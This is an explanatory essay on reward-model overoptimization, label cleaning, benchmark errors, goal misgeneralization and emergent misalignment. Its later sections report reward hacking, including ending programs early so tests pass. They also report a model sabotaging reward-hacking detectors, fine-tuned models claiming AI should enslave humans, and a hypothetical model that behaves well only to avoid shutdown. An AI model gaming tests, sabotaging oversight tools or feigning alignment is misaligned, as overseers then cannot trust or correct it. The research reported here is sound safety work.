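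### What ensembles fix

Training several reward models and combining their scores usually takes less compute than pretraining a larger one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). They compared using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the labels at random.

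With a reward model of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final best-of-n result by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement between its members eliminated overoptimization, though in reinforcement learning both methods also needed a small KL penalty. Plain averaging didn't eliminate it when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken member can still raise the average. Ensembles added to the benefit of a larger reward model, and still helped when the reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the policy.

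An ensemble works because its members make different mistakes. If five models have independent errors of equal variance, averaging their outputs reduces the error variance to a fifth. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to three-fifths. A bias in the labels affects all five models, so averaging leaves it unchanged. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help either, because the models agree. Ensembles therefore reduce finite-sample error and some of the harm from underspecification, but they don't reduce target misspecification.

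Results outside Coste and colleagues' setting fit this explanation. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles on human-annotated preferences and found that they did not prevent several ways of exploiting the reward. It also points out that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share its representations and can make the same errors as a result. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but with long training the policy still learned to raise this reward while becoming less accurate.

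### Checks to run before paying for a larger model

Developers should find out how accurate any model could be on their labels. They can estimate this by having two raters label the same few hundred pairs independently. If the raters agree on 63 per cent of pairs, a figure that Wu cites for Anthropic's data, the best possible accuracy in predicting one rater's choice is between 63 and about 75.5 per cent. It is 63 per cent if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 75.5 per cent if they split in the same proportion on every pair. A preference model with 52 billion parameters reached about 72 per cent on that data. The regression with 23 features reached 71.3 per cent, although a language model had first scored the answers on those features. A larger reward model could hardly do much better on such a test, even if it improved in other ways.

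Developers can next run a best-of-n trial, which doesn't require training a policy. They can sample 64 answers to each of about 200 prompts and use the current reward model to pick the best of the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. As in the earlier check on the policy's longest answers, both the usual raters and careful reviewers with more time, reference material or tools then score the picks. With 200 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is about 7 percentage points, so the trial will detect only fairly large changes.

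| As n grows | Would a larger reward model help? |
|---|---|
| The reward model's score rises but the usual raters' scores fall | Probably, but try an ensemble or more comparisons too |
| The usual raters' scores also rise but the careful reviewers' scores fall | Not without better labels or earlier stopping |
| All three rise | Perhaps, if the team plans to optimize further |

Reinforcement learning may move the policy further from its starting point than best-of-n can. It also uses much more KL divergence for the same effect, so a safe distance for one method isn't a safe distance for the other. Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between proxy score and gold score was more similar across the two methods. A team can therefore note the proxy score at which the careful reviewers' ratings began to fall under best-of-n, and use it as a rough warning level for reinforcement learning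 with the same reward model.

To find out which biases matter, developers can build pairs of answers in which the worse one has the usual signs of quality, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one, or a polite correction against agreement with a false belief. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to videos of robots, for example with movements that look right but don't achieve the task. If accuracy on these pairs rises steadily across two or three small reward models of increasing size, a still larger one may help. If it levels off, developers should check whether the labels favour the long or agreeable answer about as often as the models do.

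Developers should run this test even if a reward model scores well on a standard benchmark, because *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) finds that benchmark rank is an unreliable guide to a model's social biases. The paper also warns that reward models use arbitrary scales, so developers should standardise the scores before comparing the size of a bias in two models. They should repeat the whole set of tests after fixing a bias, because *Reward Bias Substitution* finds that optimisation can shift towards the remaining biases.

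How accurate the reward model must be also depends on its use. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators and found that the best ranked a robot's finished attempts well enough to select or filter them. Their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable because they tracked how far along an attempt was more closely than whether the robot was achieving the task. A team that only filters training data may not need a larger reward model, while one that trains a policy directly on the scores might. A team that switches to a larger model should keep the policy at the old KL distance until careful reviewers have judged the policy's answers.

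## Correct the data and labels

Developers with bad labels need to change the data, because a larger model can't repair the labels. For years this work had little prestige. In March 2021 Andrew Ng, the founding lead of the Google Brain research team, began a campaign to change that under the name data-centric AI. In a letter on the day of an early talk, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, he argued that AI development would move faster if it focused on data instead of models.

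### The case for holding the model fixed

In *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*, Ng (2021) proposed holding the model fixed and improving the data. The usual practice had been to download a dataset and work only on the model. He claimed that for many practical applications the neural network was "basically a solved problem", since anyone could download a good one, and that developers could now gain more from engineering the data.

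His main example was a steel plant that inspected sheets for 39 types of defect with 76 per cent accuracy and wanted 90 per cent. Several teams spent months adjusting the model and gained nothing. One of Ng's engineers then worked on the data and raised accuracy above 90 per cent in about two weeks. 1cademy's *Comparison of Improvements to Code and to Data* (2021) puts the gain from improving the data at 16.9 per cent. This must mean percentage points, since adding 16.9 to 76 gives the final accuracy of about 93 per cent in *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code* (2021), a case study from Ng's company, Landing AI.

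In one case, two labellers had drawn boxes around specks of lubricant on the steel in different but reasonable ways, and the earlier teams had never noticed. Only about 30 of roughly 10,000 images showed this defect, so correcting those labels can't explain much of the gain by itself. The team also wrote a "defect book" of definitions and had temporary workers do much of the labelling, which the plant's experts reviewed.

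This is weak evidence for a general claim. Landing AI sells the software that the engineer used, and different people did the two kinds of work. The case study also doesn't report whether the team relabelled the test images. If the team did, accuracy could have risen without a better model, because no model can match two labelling conventions at once.

Ng argues from learning theory that consistent labels reduce the error that comes from having limited data, and so matter most when data are scarce. Suppose labellers must decide whether a scratched pill is defective. If they all reject scratches longer than 2.5 millimetres, a model's error can fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples. If they disagree unpredictably, the avoidable part of the error may fall only in proportion to 1/√m, so going from 100 examples to 10,000 divides it by 10 instead of 100. Ng had worked at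 internet companies that could average out the noise in 100 million images, but a factory may have only 50. He told MIT Sloan that every factory and hospital may need a model trained on its own data.

Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google provided broader evidence that year in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. They interviewed 53 people who were building AI systems in India, Africa and the United States, mostly for high-stakes uses such as health and farming. Of these, 92 per cent had experienced a data cascade, in which an early problem with the data causes trouble much later, and 45 per cent had at least two in one project. Often the cameras, the surroundings or people's behaviour had changed since the team collected its data. The interviews show that such failures were common, but they don't measure how much of a typical system's error the failures caused.

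Academic interest was growing too. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, opened a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. That December, it hosted a workshop on data-centric AI, where authors presented 100 papers in eight hours (Ng, *The NeurIPS Data-Centric AI Workshop Was Amazing!*, 2021).

### Measure agreement on a sample

Developers can begin by having two people label the same random sample independently. The share of matching labels can look better than it is. If each person marks a random 10 per cent of images as defective, they will agree on 82 per cent of images by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 90 per cent is then only 44 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement:

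(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa. Developers should calculate it for each class where they can, because a high overall figure can hide one badly defined class.

### Find likely errors with confident learning

Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a way to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong:

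1. Train a classifier on the recorded labels with cross-validation, so that each example gets its predicted probabilities from a model that didn't train on it.
2. For each class, take the examples that carry its label and average the probability the classifier gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, choose the most probable. If there are none, leave the example out.
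4. Count the examples by recorded label and by the class chosen in step 3.
5. Scale each row of counts so that it adds up to the number of examples with that label.
6. Rank the examples by how doubtful their labels look, and review or remove the worst.

Suppose 1,000 images are labelled scratch (500), chip (300) or stain (200), and the thresholds for these classes are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70. One image labelled scratch gets probabilities of 0.35 for scratch, 0.62 for chip and 0.03 for stain. Only chip reaches its threshold, so the method counts the image as a chip mislabelled as scratch. Another image, labelled chip, gets 0.65 for scratch and 0.30 for chip. Scratch is the most probable class, but no class reaches its threshold, so the method leaves the image out of the count. Using a separate threshold for each class allows for a classifier that is more confident about some classes than others.

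In this table, the first number in each cell is the count and the second is the count after scaling.

| Recorded label | Probably a scratch | Probably a chip | Probably a stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 360 → 450 | 36 → 45 | 4 → 5 |
| Chip | 20 → 30 | 178 → 267 | 2 → 3 |
| Stain | 0 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 152 → 190 |

The first row contains 400 of the 500 images labelled scratch, so the team multiplies its counts by 1.25. The scaled off-diagonal counts add up to 93, so about 9.3 per cent of the labels are probably wrong. Nearly half of these are chips labelled scratch, so the team should look first at how its guide distinguishes chips from scratches.

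Developers can score each image by subtracting the highest probability of any other class from the probability of its recorded label, then review the 93 images with the lowest scores. The first image above scores 0.35 − 0.62 = −0.27. If they delete these images instead of relabelling them, they should give the remaining images more weight to preserve the balance of classes. For chips, the weight is 322/267, or about 1.21, because an estimated 322 images are chips and only 267 of them carry the right label.

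Any method that uses only the recorded data needs an assumption, and confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. Northcutt and colleagues prove that it then finds every error if each label is more common in its own class than in any other and the classifier's probabilities are accurate enough. But real mistakes often depend on the image too. If labellers call every faint chip a scratch, the classifier learns to do the same, and the method flags none of them. Confident learning is therefore best at finding scattered mistakes and can miss the systematic ones that move the training target. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors the method flagged in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, did not match those that people recognised.

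### Rewrite the guide, retrain and test again

Ng prefers to use disagreements between labellers to find gaps in the labelling guide, rather than settle them by majority vote as many teams do. The labellers discuss the disputed images, agree on a rule, and add it to the guide with typical examples, borderline cases and near misses. They then relabel the affected class and repeat the process until they label consistently.

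Ng also recommends discarding bad examples, such as blurred photographs. This can backfire if the deployed system will still receive them from the factory, because the data will no longer include these hard cases.

Next, the team retrains the model with the same code, so that any change comes from the data. The team should then score the old and new models on both the old and new test labels, as in these invented figures.

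| | Old test labels | New test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 76% | 85% |
| New model | 78% | 93% |

Of the 17-point difference between 76 and 93, only 8 points come from the better training data, measured on the new labels. The other 9 come from changing the test.

People should also recheck a random sample of the test set, including items where the model agrees with the label. If they check only the disagreements, every correction moves the labels towards the model's answers, and they miss any mistakes that the model shares with the labellers.

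*Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, from an MIT course, recommends using a first model to improve the data before trying different models, then alternating between the two steps.

### Errors in well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten common benchmark datasets. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged only a sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

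| Test set | Flagged | Workers checked | Confirmed as errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 275 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The average error rate over all ten was at least 3.3 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because the method misses errors. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet, they rejected the labels of 41 per cent of the flagged images and 16 per cent of the others, which implies a total near 20 per cent. But more than half of the errors they found among the unflagged images were photographs that fitted two categories. To fix those, the benchmark would have to accept more than one label per image, because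 choosing a different single label wouldn't help.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the models' rankings on the full test sets, though people often cite this study as proof that it does. The rankings reversed only on the images whose labels the workers had corrected, about 3 per cent of ImageNet. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first of 34 models on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if such images made up 9 per cent of the test set.

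One explanation they offer is that larger networks learn the labellers' systematic mistakes more closely, as theory predicts when only the larger class can represent the label error. The reversal probably overstates this effect, because they selected the images using ResNet-50's predictions and counted a correction only if the workers agreed with the label ResNet-50 proposed. This favours networks whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's, which probably include ResNet-18.

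### Fix the recipe and vary the data

A better-controlled way to measure the value of data is to keep the model and training procedure the same and vary only the data. Samir Gadre and colleagues did this in 2023 with DataComp, a contest in which entrants selected training data from 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions from the web. The organizers' code trained a standard model on each selection. The organizers' own best selection produced a model that classified 79.2 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on that task, compared with 75.5 per cent for OpenAI's model with the same architecture and training computation.

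Jeffrey Li and colleagues extended the contest to language models in 2024, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens. Their best method kept the 10 per cent of documents that a simple classifier scored highest. They trained the classifier to recognise text resembling answers to instructions or popular explanations on Reddit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these documents scored 64 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 66 per cent after more than six times as much training computation. Human judgements of a document's quality were of limited use for choosing data.

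OpenThoughts (2025) applied this approach to reasoning in more than 1,000 controlled experiments, training small models on worked solutions written by a larger one. The strongest large model was not the best teacher, and filtering out solutions that seemed wrong brought no significant gain. Label errors are therefore not always what limits a model. Solutions may teach useful methods even when their final answers are wrong.

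### What architecture and scale contribute

These contests show that data matter when the model is fixed, but the model has mattered a great deal too. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given performance about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months). Larger training runs contributed even more, accounting for 60 to 95 per cent of the total improvement.

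In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains from better methods to one change of architecture, the switch from LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time) to transformers. The advantage of transformers grew with the size of the training run, so experiments on small models had understated it.

Both studies measured how well models predict text, so they may miss data improvements that mainly help with other tasks. The contribution of better data is also hard to separate from that of a larger training budget, because the best selection of data depends on the budget, as Sachin Goyal and colleagues showed in 2024. A small, strict selection works well for a short run, but in a long run its examples repeat so often that a larger, less strict selection does better.

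Ng's claim is most plausible for a factory that can download a good network and has a few hundred inconsistently labelled images, but it is a much less plausible explanation of how that network became good.

### What strong models revealed about benchmarks in 2026

As models improve, errors in the test account for a growing share of their apparent failures. Suppose 10 per cent of a benchmark's answers are wrong, and no model gives those wrong answers. If a model solves half of the problems, only 9 per cent of its answers marked wrong are actually right. If it solves 95 per cent, the figure is 66 per cent. Three audits in 2026 found error rates far above 10 per cent.

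| Benchmark | What reviewers checked | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, February | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them | At least six engineers per task, for OpenAI | 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults |
| SWE-Bench Pro, July | All 731 public tasks by an automated filter, then the 286 it flagged | AI agents with a researcher, and separately five engineers per task, for OpenAI | 27.4% of all tasks broken according to the first group, 34.1% according to the engineers |
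| FrontierMath, June | The full set of 350 problems | Epoch AI, with AI assistance and human review | Errors in 42% |

In each SWE-bench Verified task, a model must fix a real fault in open-source software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three experts reviewed every task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks it examined had tests that accepted only a particular implementation. In one, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. Another 18.8 per cent had tests for features that the description left out.

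The faulty 59.4 per cent of audited tasks amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, although the unaudited tasks may have faults too. A model that couldn't guess the hidden requirements would therefore score at most about 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case its written reasoning included information from the software's release notes about the required parameter. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions, so higher scores increasingly reflected what the models had seen in training.

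OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A model with the higher rate passes about 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 on the lower count of broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A separate audit, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

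FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that testing GPT-5.2 models revealed faults in two problems that GPT-5.2 Pro should have received credit for solving. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version, which changed 135 problems and removed 12. In the hardest tier, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly the same, much as they had on ImageNet.

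OpenAI has an interest in these results, since it competes on all three benchmarks and funded FrontierMath. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was better suited to finding tests that reject correct work than tests that accept bad work. The SWE-Bench Pro audit checked for both, but its two groups of reviewers disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers found in 9.4 per cent of tasks and the AI-assisted review found in 4.1 per cent.

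### Cleaning labels toward the wrong standard

All of these corrections need a standard: the labelling guide in a factory, a set of test scores in DataComp, or the task description in a coding benchmark. Cleaning brings the data closer to that standard, but the standard itself may measure the wrong thing.

Ng's advice that "almost any standard is better than no standard" is sound if the aim is to make labels easy to learn, but a consistent standard can still be wrong. If scratches of 1 millimetre already let moisture into a pill, inspectors using a guide that sets the limit at 2.5 millimetres will label pills consistently but accept defective ones. The raters who scored high readings too severely could also write a guide with the same bias. They might then agree perfectly, and confident learning might flag nothing, but the best model would still be 0.083 from the intended function.

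Data selection has the same weakness. The winning filter in a contest is the one whose data most improve scores on the chosen tests, which may cover little of what users need. Even faultless software tests can leave out much of what makes code useful. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming tasks. The model's code passed the projects' own tests about 38 per cent of the time, but METR reviewed the passing code and found none of it ready to merge into the project. Typical problems were missing documentation and inadequate new tests.

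Before paying people to label 10,000 images, a team can test the labelling guide on a small sample with known results, such as pills that have already passed or failed a moisture test.

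## Judge whether the right data and loss would be enough

Suppose a team has corrected its labels, chosen a loss that is lowest for the function it wants, and trained a large enough model on enough data to come close to that function. On one view, nothing else is needed. If the model still misbehaves, some example or penalty must have encouraged the behaviour or failed to discourage it, and the team should find and change it.

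In 2021, Paul Christiano described a setting in which nobody has to collect data for every situation a model will meet. This is the best reply to the objection that collecting all that data is impossible.

### When the stakes are low

Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over a long period. Developers train the system on the decisions it actually faces and keep retraining it as new ones arrive. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on new data corrects it before the mistakes add up to anything serious. The main remaining problem is to find a good objective.

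His goal is for the system's total value to fall short of an aligned system's by at most some constant multiple of ρk√T, where ρ is the most that a single decision can change the total value, k is the number of decisions that pass before training can use the latest data, and T is the total number of decisions. The average shortfall per decision is then at most on the order of ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring the unknown constant, this limit is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. If one decision can do a million times as much damage, the limit takes 10¹⁸ decisions to reach 0.1, so it is useless in practice.

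To derive the bound, Christiano scores each decision by the value that would follow if the system made that decision and then acted as an aligned system would. The total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls on individual decisions, so a training method that learns to make good individual decisions also limits the total. The argument needs several assumptions:

- The objective scores each decision correctly, including its long-run effects.
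- The system can't corrupt its own training or quickly seize resources from people.
- Developers keep collecting data and retraining.
- Gradient descent finds a well-behaved model about as easily as a badly behaved one. The √T comes from a theorem about convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and Christiano argues without proof that something similar holds for neural networks.

The first assumption is hard to meet because people can't score decisions whose effects they don't understand, as in the vault example. Christiano himself warns that thousands of small changes can make a situation worse even if none is dangerous alone. Retraining may not correct this if the system also changes what people want. Maier and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes and then learns from the changed tastes.

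*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) includes a simulation that shows how much depends on whether mistakes are reversible. An agent earned a reward for each tree it chopped, in a world where trees grew back faster when more were standing. It learned continuously, and nobody reset the world. As it became better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing. In other runs with the same reward, trees never grew back once the last one was gone. The agent still cut them all down, and no further training could help.

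### What the data leave open

Outside the low-stakes setting, a model's first response to a new situation matters, and the training loss may not determine that response. The training target is uniquely defined only where there are data, as with the ten-piece approximation to x².

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed that this underspecification is common in practice. They trained sets of models with the same architecture and data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images. Their accuracy differed much more on distorted images, and on photographs of the retina from a type of camera absent from the training data. Developers therefore could not use the usual test scores to pick the models that would do well on these other images.

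An agent can also stay competent in a new situation but use its skills for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, during training, but could be anywhere the agent could reach during testing.

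The trained agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had both earned full reward in training, and the agent had learned something closer to going right. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization reduced it further.

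An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so success rates need a comparison. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible, and found that the agent missed a visible coin slightly less often than an invisible one. Later, *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right and tested it on 50,000 with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than the comparison, and it may have gained even that by avoiding monsters and lava, without aiming for the coin.

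The choice between two goals can be ambiguous. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not specified whether colour or shape mattered.

Shah and colleagues found similar behaviour without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues that each involved asking for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when an expression had none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", as though it had to ask something before answering.

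Competence makes this kind of failure more dangerous. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that chose a bad order, the agent kept following it and collected penalties, although it could see them. An agent acting at random would have scored better. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if a planning agent's estimate of what is desirable is biased, a better understanding of how the world works may only help it pursue the wrong goal.

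These experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Inner and outer alignment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already named such failures in 2019. They considered a trained model that searches for actions to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one that training rewarded. They used "outer alignment" for a match between the training objective and what the developers intended, and "inner alignment" for a match between the model's own objective and the training objective. Outer misalignment is close to what we have called target misspecification, while CoinRun resembles an inner alignment failure, since the reward was correct.

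Others use "inner" more broadly. Shah and colleagues apply it to any misgeneralized goal, whether or not the model contains a search process. Maier and colleagues apply it to the whole difference between the trained model and the function with the lowest risk, including any part caused by a lack of capacity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both kinds of failure can occur in the same system.

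Christiano finds the two terms useful for intuition but thinks they don't divide the problem cleanly enough for research. If an objective has to be right only on the training inputs, something else determines what the model does on other inputs. If it has to be right on every possible input, finding such an objective may be hopeless.

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the split makes alignment harder than it needs to be. To solve the outer problem, developers need an objective that scores every outcome correctly, including strange ones that a capable system would seek out because their scores are too high. To solve the inner problem, they must train the model to pursue exactly that objective. Turner thinks neither is necessary, because a loss is a tool for shaping what a model learns and needn't describe the goal. For example, many people learn to be kind even though the reward signals in their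 brains don't define kindness.

Turner is right that a loss can produce good behaviour without fully describing it. But to use a loss this way, developers need to know how each round of training will change a model's behaviour in new situations. Nobody can yet predict this reliably, so his approach replaces the problem of specifying a perfect objective with another unsolved problem.

### A third kind of error, or missing data?

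In CoinRun, the reward was correct, and later training showed that the network could represent the intended behaviour. More levels with the coin on the right would not have helped. This might therefore be seen as a third kind of error, separate from both class misspecification and target misspecification.

The main reason to blame the data for the CoinRun failure is that better data fixed it. Once some training levels have the coin elsewhere, an agent that ignores the coin earns less than one that looks for it. The training target is then the intended behaviour on those levels too, and any remaining failure is finite-sample or optimization error. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun test and also found that more varied levels prevented the failure. Maier and colleagues similarly trace misgeneralization to the difference between the training data and the world.

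A few such cases may not be enough, however. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is nearly always in one corner during training. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in one training maze in 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may well produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90 per cent of mazes after deployment, and the mouse loses 0.8 in each of them, its average will be 0.72 below the best.

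Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the objective as well as the data. An agent's regret in a maze is how far its score falls below the best achievable score there. Minimax-regret training searches for the mazes where the agent's regret is highest and trains the agent on those. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0.8 in some mazes, so training that gets within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret would not produce it. The researchers prove that any agent this close to the lowest worst-case regret does nearly as well as possible under every mixture of mazes. In their experiments, agents trained with current methods of this type misgeneralized less than agents trained in the ordinary way, though they sometimes still failed. The guarantee assumes that developers can generate the mazes that expose a wrong goal and reward the agent correctly in them.

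Those assumptions often fail, which is the best reason to treat misgeneralization as a separate problem. Developers can vary a coin's position in a training game, but they can't anticipate every feature of the world that stays the same throughout training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants when it should have learned to arrange meetings the way its user prefers. In a more extreme case, a model behaves well only because it predicts that developers would otherwise shut it down. It acts exactly as a trustworthy model would on every training example, so no loss computed from its outputs can distinguish the two. Whether training produces one or the other depends on the architecture, the optimizer and what the model learned earlier.

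If anyone can construct an input on which the intended and unintended behaviours differ, and label it correctly, a development team can treat the failure as missing data. If no one can, the team needs another kind of evidence, for example from examining the model's internal computation.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

The agents in the games met unfamiliar versions of a familiar task, but language models can also carry a lesson from one task to others that seem unrelated. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with replies that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower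 on a wider set of questions.

Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In their most informative comparison, they kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples didn't produce the misaligned answers, so the model had apparently learned from the circumstances in which it gave the code as well as from the code itself. Later that year, OpenAI researchers found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour.

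In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the intended task. Its researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early so that tests appeared to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in ways that training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for a safety project, in 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage tools for detecting reward hacking. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts improved its behaviour in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

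The researchers could prevent most of the spread from cheating to wider misbehaviour by stopping the cheating or by using more varied safety training. They also tried leaving the reward unchanged and telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost whenever it could, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

This technique is called inoculation prompting. Daniel Tan and colleagues had demonstrated it a month earlier with a harmless habit. They fine-tuned a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, and included an instruction in the training prompts to always speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still in capitals. The instruction had already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to adopt it as a general habit.

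Supporters of the data-and-loss view can fairly claim these results, because a prompt is part of the training data and changing it fixed the problem. In Anthropic's experiment, the change also removed much of the target misspecification on the coding tasks. The reward had favoured cheating when the developers wanted honest work, but with the extra line, cheating was roughly what the prompt allowed.

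But the results also show that a training target reveals little about behaviour outside the training tasks. Neither Betley's examples nor the coding rewards specified how to answer a question about humans and AI. Two datasets with identical answers led to very different behaviour on such questions, and developers had to find the difference by experiment because nobody could have calculated it from the loss. Inoculation prompting therefore partly supports Turner, since the researchers improved the model's general behaviour without making the reward describe that behaviour any better.

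### Ten failures that automated researchers reduced

The most encouraging recent evidence for the data-and-loss view is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received scores on three to five public benchmarks.

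The rules barred agents from training on benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and the evaluation rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Chen and colleagues then tested the results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations.

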